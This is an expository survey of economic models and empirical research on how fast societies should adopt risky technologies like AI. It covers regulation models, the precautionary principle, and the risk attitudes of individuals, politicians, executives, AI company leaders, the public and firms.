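In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors will be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. If people initially think there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and that it would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, the chance that one is coming falls to 27% after ten years without a disaster and 12% after twenty.

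A sector should adopt the new technology once the gain from using it now is greater than the expected loss from a disaster now:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The product μλη is the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster. It multiplies the probability μ that a disaster is coming by its arrival rate λ and the chance η that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that can't switch back, which consists of the old technology's output and damage δ that exceeds the benefit α, over the whole future, discounted at rate ρ.

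If sectors differ only in how much harm they could do, the least dangerous should adopt first. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as the fear of disaster fades.

Less obviously, faster improvement in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Suppose the new technology is 25% better than the old one, a disaster would do twice as much damage as the technology does good, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 5%. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the highest acceptable yearly chance of an irreversible disaster is 0.26%. If it improves by 4%, the limit falls to 0.16%. The potential damage grows as the technology becomes more capable, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up relatively little. Faster improvement also widens the new technology's lead, which can favour earlier adoption at first,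 but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the reasons for caution eventually outweigh this.

The result depends on damage growing in proportion to the technology's abilities, which is plausible for cyberattacks or disinformation. If the damage had a fixed size, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Separate taxes for each sector could correct this, but a single tax for the whole economy usually could not. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses would still help.

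### Learning by using the technology

In that model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, where people discover harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover that it is harmful before they decide what to do in the second.

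Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below one-third. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period when people learn by using AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If people can abandon it later | If adoption is irreversible |
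|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 78% |
| One third | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

At a 40% chance of harm, adopting AI loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but the prospect of continuing to use it if it turns out to be safe is worth 0.54. If people can abandon AI later, trying it is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm. (A sign error in Gans's January 2024 draft would put this limit at 90%.) If they can't abandon it, they still learn more from wider use, but it also commits them to more damage, so the best choice is often to adopt AI in only part of the economy.

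These papers differ on how people find out what is dangerous, and the answer depends on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. People can learn about an extinction risk only from smaller failures, like the 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents. Gans's argument is therefore a good reason to release systems whose worst failures are recoverable, but a much weaker reason to release systems that might kill everyone.

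### A limit on the speed of scaling

People probably learn about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns in both ways. It cares less about the harms than society does, or gets more than its share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how reckless it is, and wants the rule that does best in the worst case.

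The best rule caps how far the company may scale by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company can scale as it likes without penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other scheme gives a better worst-case guarantee.

If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't improve on its own plan, and the cap limits the company to that plan. If the company knows more, it may stop short of the cap because it has seen bad news or wants to wait for more evidence. Any reason strong enough to slow a company that underweights harms is also strong enough to justify slowing down for society's sake. Society therefore does at least as well as it would under the regulator's plan.

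The proof holds only if the company is more willing to take risks than society is. If fear of lawsuits made a company too timid, for example, a cap could not speed it up. The theorem also doesn't determine where the cap should be, which depends on what the regulator believes about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, and the problem of enforcement, to democratic debate.

### Limiting both danger and delay

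Waiting also gives researchers time to make a technology safer, but nobody knows how much safer a month of research makes it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly risk of losing control of AI stays within a ceiling and that no stage of development arrives more than a year late, since a longer delay could let a rival country take the lead.

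Gan distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk comes from being in a dangerous situation, such as running a powerful AI model, and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as building a stronger model. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligence can lower the step risk but adds to state risks such as asteroid strikes. This is the same trade-off as in Binder's model.

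Gan uses a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI, developed at full speed, goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan sets the ceiling on risk at about 5% a month for three companies combined. Without any safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Gan infers from the scenario that if the companies used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task 17.2 months.

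A year of delay extends the companies' original 18 months to 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan infers (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the inferred value. For the first year, companies use all their computing power for safety research. They then follow their original development path a year late. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, this lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers get no service for the whole 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy works.

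These results depend on several assumptions:

- What researchers learn from weaker models has to protect people from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI improves, the policy fails even at the inferred productivity.
- Companies have to obey the rules, and somebody has to be able to measure the monthly risk.
- The productivity figure is a guess based on a guess. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and treats that regulation as a 12-month pause.

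The scenario's risk estimate is also very high. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum productivity would fall from 57% to about 21% of the inferred value. The ceiling still allows a lot of risk, since 5% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe.

Slowing down can even be harmful. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts research on stronger models to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models.

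### The precautionary principle

Many people would still say that a society facing a possible catastrophe should be cautious. The best-known official statement of this idea is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. However, the declaration doesn't specify how much anyone should do.

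Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require people to take a specified precaution if an activity might cause a specified type of harm and the evidence for this meets a specified standard. For AI, the harm could be extinction, the standard of evidence could be a plausible explanation of how it might happen, and the precaution could be a ban.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a precautionary principle forbids every option. If the possibility of serious harm is enough to ban AI, it is also enough to forbid the ban, since a ban might delay cures for fatal diseases or leave AI to authoritarian states. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. His objection is decisive against versions that accept any possible harm as grounds for action, but it doesn't apply to the Rio Declaration, which only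 rejects using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone protective measures.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. He recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only under conditions he takes from John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
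- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner also counts only realistic threats, so that people can't block everything by citing far-fetched ones. For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet, especially for people who need a cure for a fatal disease. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, which it does not if holding back has its own serious chance of catastrophe.

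Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps the general form but requires the precaution to be proportionate to the threat. The version of the principle that people use to justify a precaution must not also forbid it, and among the precautions that pass this test, they should prefer the one that sacrifices the least. If the standard of evidence is low enough for a vague story about AI causing extinction to justify a ban, then an equally vague story about a pandemic that AI could have stopped counts against the ban. A higher standard might support the ban if the evidence for an AI disaster were much better than the evidence for the pandemic. If a temporary cap on scaling gave the same protection, it would be preferable because it would sacrifice less.

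Both repairs answer Sunstein, but people then have to agree on which threats are realistic and how good the evidence is. According to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, the experts who signed a 2023 open letter were following the precautionary principle. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, with hindsight, the letter was premature, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. Losing that knowledge is a real drawback of pausing, but the lack of harm is a weaker argument, since a risk may have been unwise to take even if it turned out well.

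### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

The strongest argument against waiting is that the present is already dangerous. If humanity faces a constant 0.1% chance of extinction every year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that if technology stood still at today's level, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

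In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity survives in the long run only if that risk eventually falls towards zero. If it does, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity has to pass through a period with a 0.2% risk each year. If the period lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance is 90%. If the risk never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, although faster progress may bring it sooner.

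Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the risk to fall. As in Jones's models, richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from extinction, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In the model, a society starts by accepting every new technology and letting the risk rise, then spends so much on safety that the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curves in which pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. With γ at 1.5 and a current risk of about 0.1% a year, the risk peaks in about 25 years and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival.

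The argument needs four things to be true.

First, γ must be above 1. Otherwise extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never spends enough on safety, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. The evidence on whether γ is above 1 is as mixed as it was for Jones's cutoffs.

Second, progress must speed up evenly. If weapons improve faster but defences don't, the dangerous period becomes worse instead of shorter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else makes extinction certain when survival had been possible.

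Third, governments must respond to danger reasonably well. A commenter on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, passes on Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as if the whole world chose it together to maximise utility. Real governments compete with one another and may neglect dangers that mostly threaten other people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

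Fourth, most of the danger must be state risk. If the danger comes from the act of developing a technology, which is step risk, speed may not help. If halving the development time doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, and if it quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles. In Jones's single gamble, the total stays the same. Good policy makes faster progress more likely to reduce step risk, but mainly where one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does.

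In the summary of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanently stopping all technological progress, but a poor reason to rush a single dangerous technology. In the 2024 model, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises humanity's chance of survival only from 65% to about 65.7%. If the leap added a one-time risk of just over 1%, it would do more harm than good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model improves safety partly by leading to stricter regulation.

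### Why it can be best to avert only one disaster

AI and standing still may both be dangerous, but *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society can be wrong to avert every disaster whose prevention would, on its own, be worth the cost. In the paper's example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless averted, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. With γ at 2 and no discounting, welfare is −1/C₀ − 1/C₁, where C₀ is consumption now and C₁ is consumption later.

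| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Considered separately, each project is worth its price of 35% of consumption, because people would give up 40% to avert one disaster while the other still threatened them. But after paying for one, they would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the second, which is less than the 35% it costs. The first project leaves them poorer today, so a further sacrifice hurts more, and richer later, so they need the second project less.

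Dealing with the worst disaster first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which averting the first seems to offer by far the most benefit for its cost, yet the best plan is to avert only the other two.

Extinction works differently from these disasters, which only reduce consumption. Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks of 10% each. Its chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing one risk raises that by 9 percentage points, to 90%, and removing the other then adds 10. Removing each extinction risk makes it slightly more valuable to remove the next, because somebody is more likely to be alive to benefit. Very expensive precautions can still crowd one another out, because people pay for all of them from the same income.

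## How individuals differ in the risks they accept

Whether a person would wait or go ahead depends partly on their attitude to risk, which is represented in the models by a number such as γ or the exponent in Buchak's formula. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure this attitude, mostly with small sums of money or questions about everyday life. They find that people differ widely, and that politicians and business leaders are often more willing to take risks than average.

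### How researchers measure attitudes to risk

One way to measure how much risk people accept is to offer them real bets. In *Individual risk attitudes* (2009; journal version 2011), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues gave 450 adults in Germany a series of choices between a safe payment and a coin flip for €300 or nothing. The safe payment rose from zero to €190 in steps of €10, and participants had a one in seven chance of receiving the money. About 78% of participants preferred a safe payment smaller than €150, the coin flip's average value, while 13% were roughly risk-neutral and 9% chose the coin flip even when the safe payment was larger than €150.

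Asking people to rate their willingness to take risks, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very"), is much cheaper than running bets. The same 450 people answered this question more than 20 minutes before the bets. Those who gave higher ratings also tended to require a larger safe payment to give up a bet, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, income and many other differences. The ratings therefore help predict behaviour.

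A person can be bold in one part of life and careful in another. Interviewers in a German survey asked 22,019 people about their willingness to take risks in general and in driving, money, sport, careers and health. The correlations between these answers were typically about 0.5, so one answer accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another. Answers to the general question were the best all-round predictor of behaviour, but answers to each specific question predicted behaviour better in its own area. An increase of one standard deviation in willingness to take career risks went with a 43% higher chance of being self-employed, and the same increase for health risks went with a 20% higher chance of smoking. Answers to a question about investing an imaginary €100,000 predicted who owned shares, but not who smoked or was self-employed.

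A person who seems cautious on one measure of risk-taking may seem bold on another. In 2017 the psychologist Renato Frey and colleagues gave about 1,500 adults 39 such measures. People's behaviour in the experimental tasks was only weakly related to how they described themselves, and their results on one task were a poor guide to their results on another.

Many of these measures also do not separate risk tolerance from risk estimates. Someone may avoid skiing because they dislike danger or because they rate its danger higher than other people do. In 2002 Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz introduced a questionnaire that separates the two. It covers financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks, and respondents rate how likely they are to do each activity, how risky it seems and how much they would gain from it. Among the students they tested, differences between men and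 women and between areas of life came mainly from how the students judged the risks and benefits, rather than from their attitude to a risk of a given size.

### What small bets can tell us about catastrophes

A γ estimated from an experiment with bets is an unreliable input to a model of extinction risk, because the same choice can imply very different values of γ depending on how much of a person's wealth is counted. Suppose someone is indifferent between €100 for certain and the coin flip for €300. If the calculation counts only the money in the experiment, γ is 0.37. If it includes savings of €50,000, γ has to be about 240 to explain the same caution, because €300 hardly changes the person's wealth. In Jones's single gamble, someone with a γ of 0.37 would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, while someone with a γ of 240 would accept a risk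 of at most about 1 in 340,000.

This is Rabin's problem again, and larger sums reduce it but don't remove it. Dohmen and colleagues derived values of γ mostly between 1 and 10 from the question about investing €100,000 and information on people's wealth. That range is too wide to narrow down Jones's cutoffs much, since they differ greatly even between a γ of 1 and a γ of 3.

Bets in experiments also differ from catastrophes in that the participants know the odds, can usually only win, and decide only for themselves. Somebody who plays safe when €300 is at stake might still gamble with other people's lives, as many participants did in the surveys on catastrophe aversion. Small bets can show which groups are more cautious than others, but not what probability of extinction any group would accept.

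### Age, sex and country

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison between countries, covering 80,000 people in 76 countries that together hold about 90% of the world's population. The researchers measured willingness to take risks by combining a self-rating with five imaginary choices between a safe payment and a coin flip, with the sums adjusted to local incomes.

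The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East, and Western Europeans are relatively cautious. But differences between countries account for only 9% of the variation between individuals. Random errors in people's answers make this share look too small. On a very conservative assumption about those errors it would be about 27%, so most of the variation would still be among people in the same country.

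Women were more cautious than men in 95% of the countries, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in all of them. The gap averaged about a fifth of a standard deviation worldwide, and Dohmen and colleagues found a gap of about a quarter in Germany. Both gaps are small. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation means that a randomly chosen woman is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen man about 43% of the time.

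Age matters more. Falk and colleagues' estimates imply that a 70-year-old is nearly 0.6 standard deviations less willing to take risks than a 20-year-old of the same sex in the same country. The decline appears in richer and poorer countries alike. In Germany, taller people and people with well-educated parents were also somewhat more willing to take risks. Still, age, sex and height together explained only about 12% of the variation in Germans' answers, so they are poor predictors of any one person's attitude to risk.

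Two of these patterns differ from what the models of AI risk imply. In Bostrom's model, old people should want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose, but surveys find that they are more cautious. In Jones's model, the rich should accept less extinction risk than the poor, yet Germans with higher incomes described themselves as more willing to take risks. These findings may not contradict the models, because the surveys measure attitudes to everyday risks, whereas the models calculate what people should accept given how much they could gain or lose. Wealth protects people from the effects of losing a bet or a job, but not from extinction. Similarly, an old person who avoids risky investments might accept a risky treatment for a fatal illness.

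### Politicians

The people who decide about dangerous technologies are not a random sample of the population. Politics may attract bold people, because one election can end a career that a candidate has spent years on. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013) found that members of the Bundestag rated themselves as more willing to take risks than even self-employed people did.

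The researchers also surveyed four German state parliaments. The 298 politicians who replied gave an average rating of 6.4 on the scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.8 for the public. That difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, nearly three times the gap between German men and women. The difference between politicians and the public remained when the researchers compared politicians with citizens of the same age, sex and education, and when they included only citizens with a strong interest in politics. The politicians also made riskier choices in an imaginary investment.

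This is fairly good evidence that German politicians see themselves as bold, but weaker evidence of how they would act, since nobody had real money at stake and only about a quarter of the politicians replied. Politicians may also like to call themselves risk-takers, because voters and colleagues associate boldness with leadership.

Experiments give a more complicated picture. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians were less cautious than students when they stood to gain, but less inclined to gamble when they stood to lose. They still broke the rules of expected utility, though less often than the students. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that they were at least as prone to common errors as other people. The politicians' willingness to gamble depended strongly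 on the wording in a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which 155 members completed. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

If rewording a question can change the answer, a politician may have no fixed tolerance for risk. An adviser who describes a pause in AI development as "lives lost to disease" could get a different decision from one who describes it as "lives protected from AI".

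Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians were more likely than other people to continue a failing project because they had already invested in it, and to favour whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Politicians can have both tendencies without liking risk. Attachment to the status quo is a reason to hold back a new technology, but once a government has spent heavily on one, both tendencies favour continuing with it.

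### Entrepreneurs and chief executives

Many people who run AI companies founded them, so research on entrepreneurs is relevant. *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) compared 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 other employees in the Netherlands. In its main analysis, an entrepreneur is someone who founded, inherited or took over a company, helps to run it and owns at least 5% of it.

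Entrepreneurs rated themselves as more willing to take risks than managers did, and managers rated themselves as more willing than other employees did. When the participants made choices with real money, the difference between entrepreneurs and managers disappeared, but both groups were still less risk-averse than other employees. All three groups disliked unknown odds to about the same degree.

Entrepreneurs were less loss-averse than both managers and other employees. In this test, participants could accept or refuse a coin flip that would win them €6 or lose them between €1 and €10. Someone who cares twice as much about a loss as about an equal gain will accept a possible loss of up to €3. The sums are far too small for diminishing returns to explain such caution, so the test measures loss aversion. Koudstaal and colleagues can't tell whether people with little fear of losses start companies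 or whether running a company makes people less afraid of losing. They found that self-ratings are related to attitudes to risk, losses and unknown odds, so a high self-rating doesn't show which of these makes a person bold.

The evidence on chief executives is similar but relies more on questionnaires. In 2013, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri reported a survey of more than 1,000 chief executives that included hypothetical gambles over their lifetime income. On average, the executives were more tolerant of risk and much more optimistic than the general population.

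An overconfident person can take the same gamble as a risk-tolerant one, but because they think it is safer or more profitable than it is. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfidence in how American chief executives treated their stock options, which let them buy their own company's shares at a fixed price. An executive's job and fortune already depend heavily on the company, so it is usually sensible to use the options early and sell the shares. Some executives held valuable options until just before they expired, apparently because they expected the share price to keep rising. On average they did not profit from waiting, which suggests they had no special knowledge.

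In a 2008 paper, Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company, and that investors reacted worse to their acquisitions. They treated holding on to stock options as a sign of overconfidence. It could also be a sign of high risk tolerance, so they checked their results against press reports that described executives as confident or cautious. This check makes overconfidence a more plausible explanation but can't rule out risk tolerance, since journalists may describe an executive who tolerates risk as confident.

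Politicians can be overconfident too. In *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, which again covers Belgium, Canada and Israel, Sheffer and Loewen found that members of parliament who felt surer of re-election were more willing to take risks. They distinguished politicians whose confidence was justified from those who overestimated their chances, and linked overestimation to riskier decisions.

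The technology example, in which success adds 25 and ruin subtracts 100, shows why these traits need separate names. The table shows how much risk each of four people would accept.

| Person | Highest estimate of ruin they would accept | Highest actual risk they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | 20% | 20% |
| Gives the worst outcome extra weight, with r(p) = p² | 10.6% | 10.6% |
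| Cares twice as much about losses as about gains | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Maximises expected utility but thinks every risk is half its real size | 20% | 40% |

An overconfident person has an ordinary tolerance for risk and would refuse a gamble they believed had a 25% chance of ruin, so better evidence could change their decision.

Founders' lower loss aversion is a reason to expect heads of AI companies to accept more risk than most people would. But these studies describe averages, and they measured attitudes to risking a few euros or a career, so they don't show how any particular founder would treat a chance of extinction.

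### What heads of AI companies say about the danger

The heads of several AI companies have commented publicly on the danger. The table includes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sundar Pichai of Google.

| Who and when | Statement | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2015, email to Musk | Humanity almost certainly can't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first | Belief that others would build it anyway |
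| Musk, July 2023, at the launch of xAI | He would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause doesn't seem realistic | Belief that others would build it anyway |
| Musk, February 2025, on Joe Rogan's podcast | There is a 20% chance of annihilation | Estimate |
| Pichai, June 2025, on Lex Fridman's podcast | The underlying risk is quite high, but people would unite against it if it grew | Estimate, and confidence in society's response |
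| Musk, July 2025, at the launch of the Grok 4 model | He would like to be alive to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly | Tolerance, without a number |
| Hassabis, July 2025, on Lex Fridman's podcast | The risk is above zero and probably not negligible, but he won't put a number on it | Estimate, without a number |
| Amodei, September 2025, at an Axios event | There is a 25% chance that things go really badly | Estimate |
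| Amodei, November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | A full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, but Anthropic would stop if it decided that safe AI was impossible | Belief that others would build it, and a limit to tolerance |

Leaders who put the chance of disaster at 20% or 25% and carry on may expect a rival's version of the technology to be more dangerous, as the case of Anthropic's founders showed. Altman made a similar argument in his email, months before he and Musk announced OpenAI.

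The belief that others would go ahead is also convenient for anyone who wants to go ahead, and each company that acts on it makes it more accurate for the rest. Outsiders can therefore learn more from how a leader would respond if every country agreed to a halt and could enforce it. A leader who continued only because of competitors should welcome the agreement, while one who opposed it because the benefits of AI were worth the danger would be showing a real tolerance for risk.

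By this test, Musk's 2023 statement suggests a low tolerance for risk, and his 2025 remark suggests a high one. Amodei's position is harder to classify. He calls a full stop undesirable, which suggests that he would accept some danger for the benefits. But he expects careful development to reduce the danger, so the risk he would accept may be far below 25%. None of the statements in the table gives the highest chance of catastrophe that the speaker would accept.

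Public statements are imperfect evidence even of how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is. A high estimate can make a company's product sound powerful or its leader sound honest, and a low one can reassure investors. Private messages such as Altman's email to Musk are better evidence, although Altman was also trying to persuade him.

### What the public would accept

Opinion polls show that most Americans want more caution than AI companies do, but pollsters rarely ask about probabilities. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable,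 or never build it.

Most people who demand proof that a technology is safe probably mean that they want much better evidence than they have now. Taken literally, the demand would mean accepting no risk, yet the same people drive cars and take medicines that nobody has proved completely safe. The risk they say they would accept also depends on which benefits they imagine.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 people in the United States in November and December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was among the top three hopes of 48%, more than any other benefit. The most common fear was job loss, which 64% shared. In Jones's models, longer lives justify far more risk than higher consumption does, so the most common hope is also the one that could justify the most risk. However, someone who expects to lose their job has less to gain even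 if AI turns out to be safe.

People inside AI companies expect much larger changes from AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

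In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and how much time it will save, rather than about how the labour market works. Experience may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic's employees use AI more intensively than most people. They also chose to work for a company whose success depends on AI, so their optimism may be part of why they joined.

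The survey asked about expectations, which affect how much risk is worth taking, but not about acceptable risk itself. An economic model based on people's answers gave median American growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the employees. Suppose each group expected its own rate to last forever with AI and growth of 2% without it, and used Jones's single-gamble model with his standard value of life and discount rate. If γ is 1, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is about 20% for the public and 52% for the employees. If γ is 2, the figures are 3.4% and 5.7%. Employees of an AI company could therefore accept a larger risk than the public even if both had the same attitude to risk.

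## How organisations shape the risks they take

The people who run companies rarely decide alone, and much of what they put at risk belongs to others. Shareholders, liability law, rivals and routine can lead a company to take risks that few of its staff would take for themselves, or to turn down risks that its owners would welcome.

### Measuring a company's risk tolerance

Decision analysts, who advise companies on risky investments, often summarise a company's attitude to risk as a sum of money, R, which they call its corporate risk tolerance. They put R into an exponential utility function:

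u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R)

where x is the company's gain or loss. The smaller R is, the more a loss hurts compared with an equal gain.

Suppose a company has an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $50 million, which is an average gain of $25 million. The gamble is worth as much to the company as the certain sum with the same expected utility. In millions of dollars, that sum is

−R × ln(½e^(−100/R) + ½e^(50/R))

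With R at $50 million, the gamble is worth about −$18 million, so the company would pay up to about $18 million to get out of it. With R at $500 million, it is worth about +$19 million. The company is roughly indifferent if R is $100 million, which suggests that analysts can measure R by asking executives for the largest sum r at which they would still accept an even chance of winning r or losing half of r.

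Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, typically found that a company's R was about one-sixth of the book value of its equity (the owners' stake recorded in its accounts). His data came from only three companies, in the oil and chemical industries. Two of his associates, Peter McNamee and John Celona, recommended setting R at 20% of the company's market value instead. By their rule, a company worth $250 million should refuse the gamble above and one worth $2.5 billion should accept it.

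Oil companies seem more cautious than these rules suggest. In *Risk Propensity and Firm Performance*, Walls and Dyer (1996) inferred petroleum companies' utility functions from their investments. They found much smaller values of R, which did not rise in proportion to company size. To compare large and small companies, they developed a Risk Tolerance Ratio that adjusts for size. However, the method needs the right probabilities, because a company that is too pessimistic about finding oil will look risk-averse even if it is not.

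In *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, Smith (2004) argues that most large companies are too cautious for their shareholders. A shareholder with a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 and $10,000 of shares in a $10 billion company bears a millionth of each loss, so they would want the company to act as if its risk tolerance, R, were $100 billion. The 20% rule gives an R of only $2 billion. A manager with a typical attitude to risk and all their wealth in the company would want an R of one-sixth of its value, close to what Howard found. Smith concludes that the usual figures may reflect managers' interests, which managers are legally required to set aside.

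R also limits how large a chance of ruin a company will accept. *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* shows that a company should stake no more than about three times R on a venture with a 1 in 20 chance of losing the whole stake, however large the possible gain. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so even an infinite prize can't justify a chance of losing L greater than e^(−L/R). The table applies this limit to the loss of the whole company.

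| R compared with the company's value | Highest acceptable chance of losing the company |
|---|---|
| One-fifth (McNamee and Celona's rule) | 0.7% |
| Equal (Smith's minimum for diversified shareholders) | 37% |
| Ten times (Smith's example shareholder) | 90% |

Shareholders can accept risks that might bankrupt a company because their other investments would survive. Smith explicitly assumes that the company's gambles are independent of all other risks in the economy. A global catastrophe would kill the shareholders and destroy their other investments, so his argument does not justify risking one.

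### Targets instead of probabilities

James March and Zur Shapira, in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), concluded that managers give little attention to estimates of probability and a great deal to whether they will meet important performance targets. Managers also distinguish sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they see as part of the job.

A target can reverse a manager's choice even if their attitude to risk stays the same. Suppose one project will certainly earn 50, and another has a 30% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns 10. The safe project earns more on average (50 versus 37), and a manager who has to reach 40 will choose it, but a manager who has to reach 60 can do so only with the risky one. A company on the edge of bankruptcy may become more careful, because its managers are then focused on survival instead of the target.

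For this reason, R may not reliably predict what a company will do next. An AI company that accepts little risk while it leads may accept much more after a rival overtakes it.

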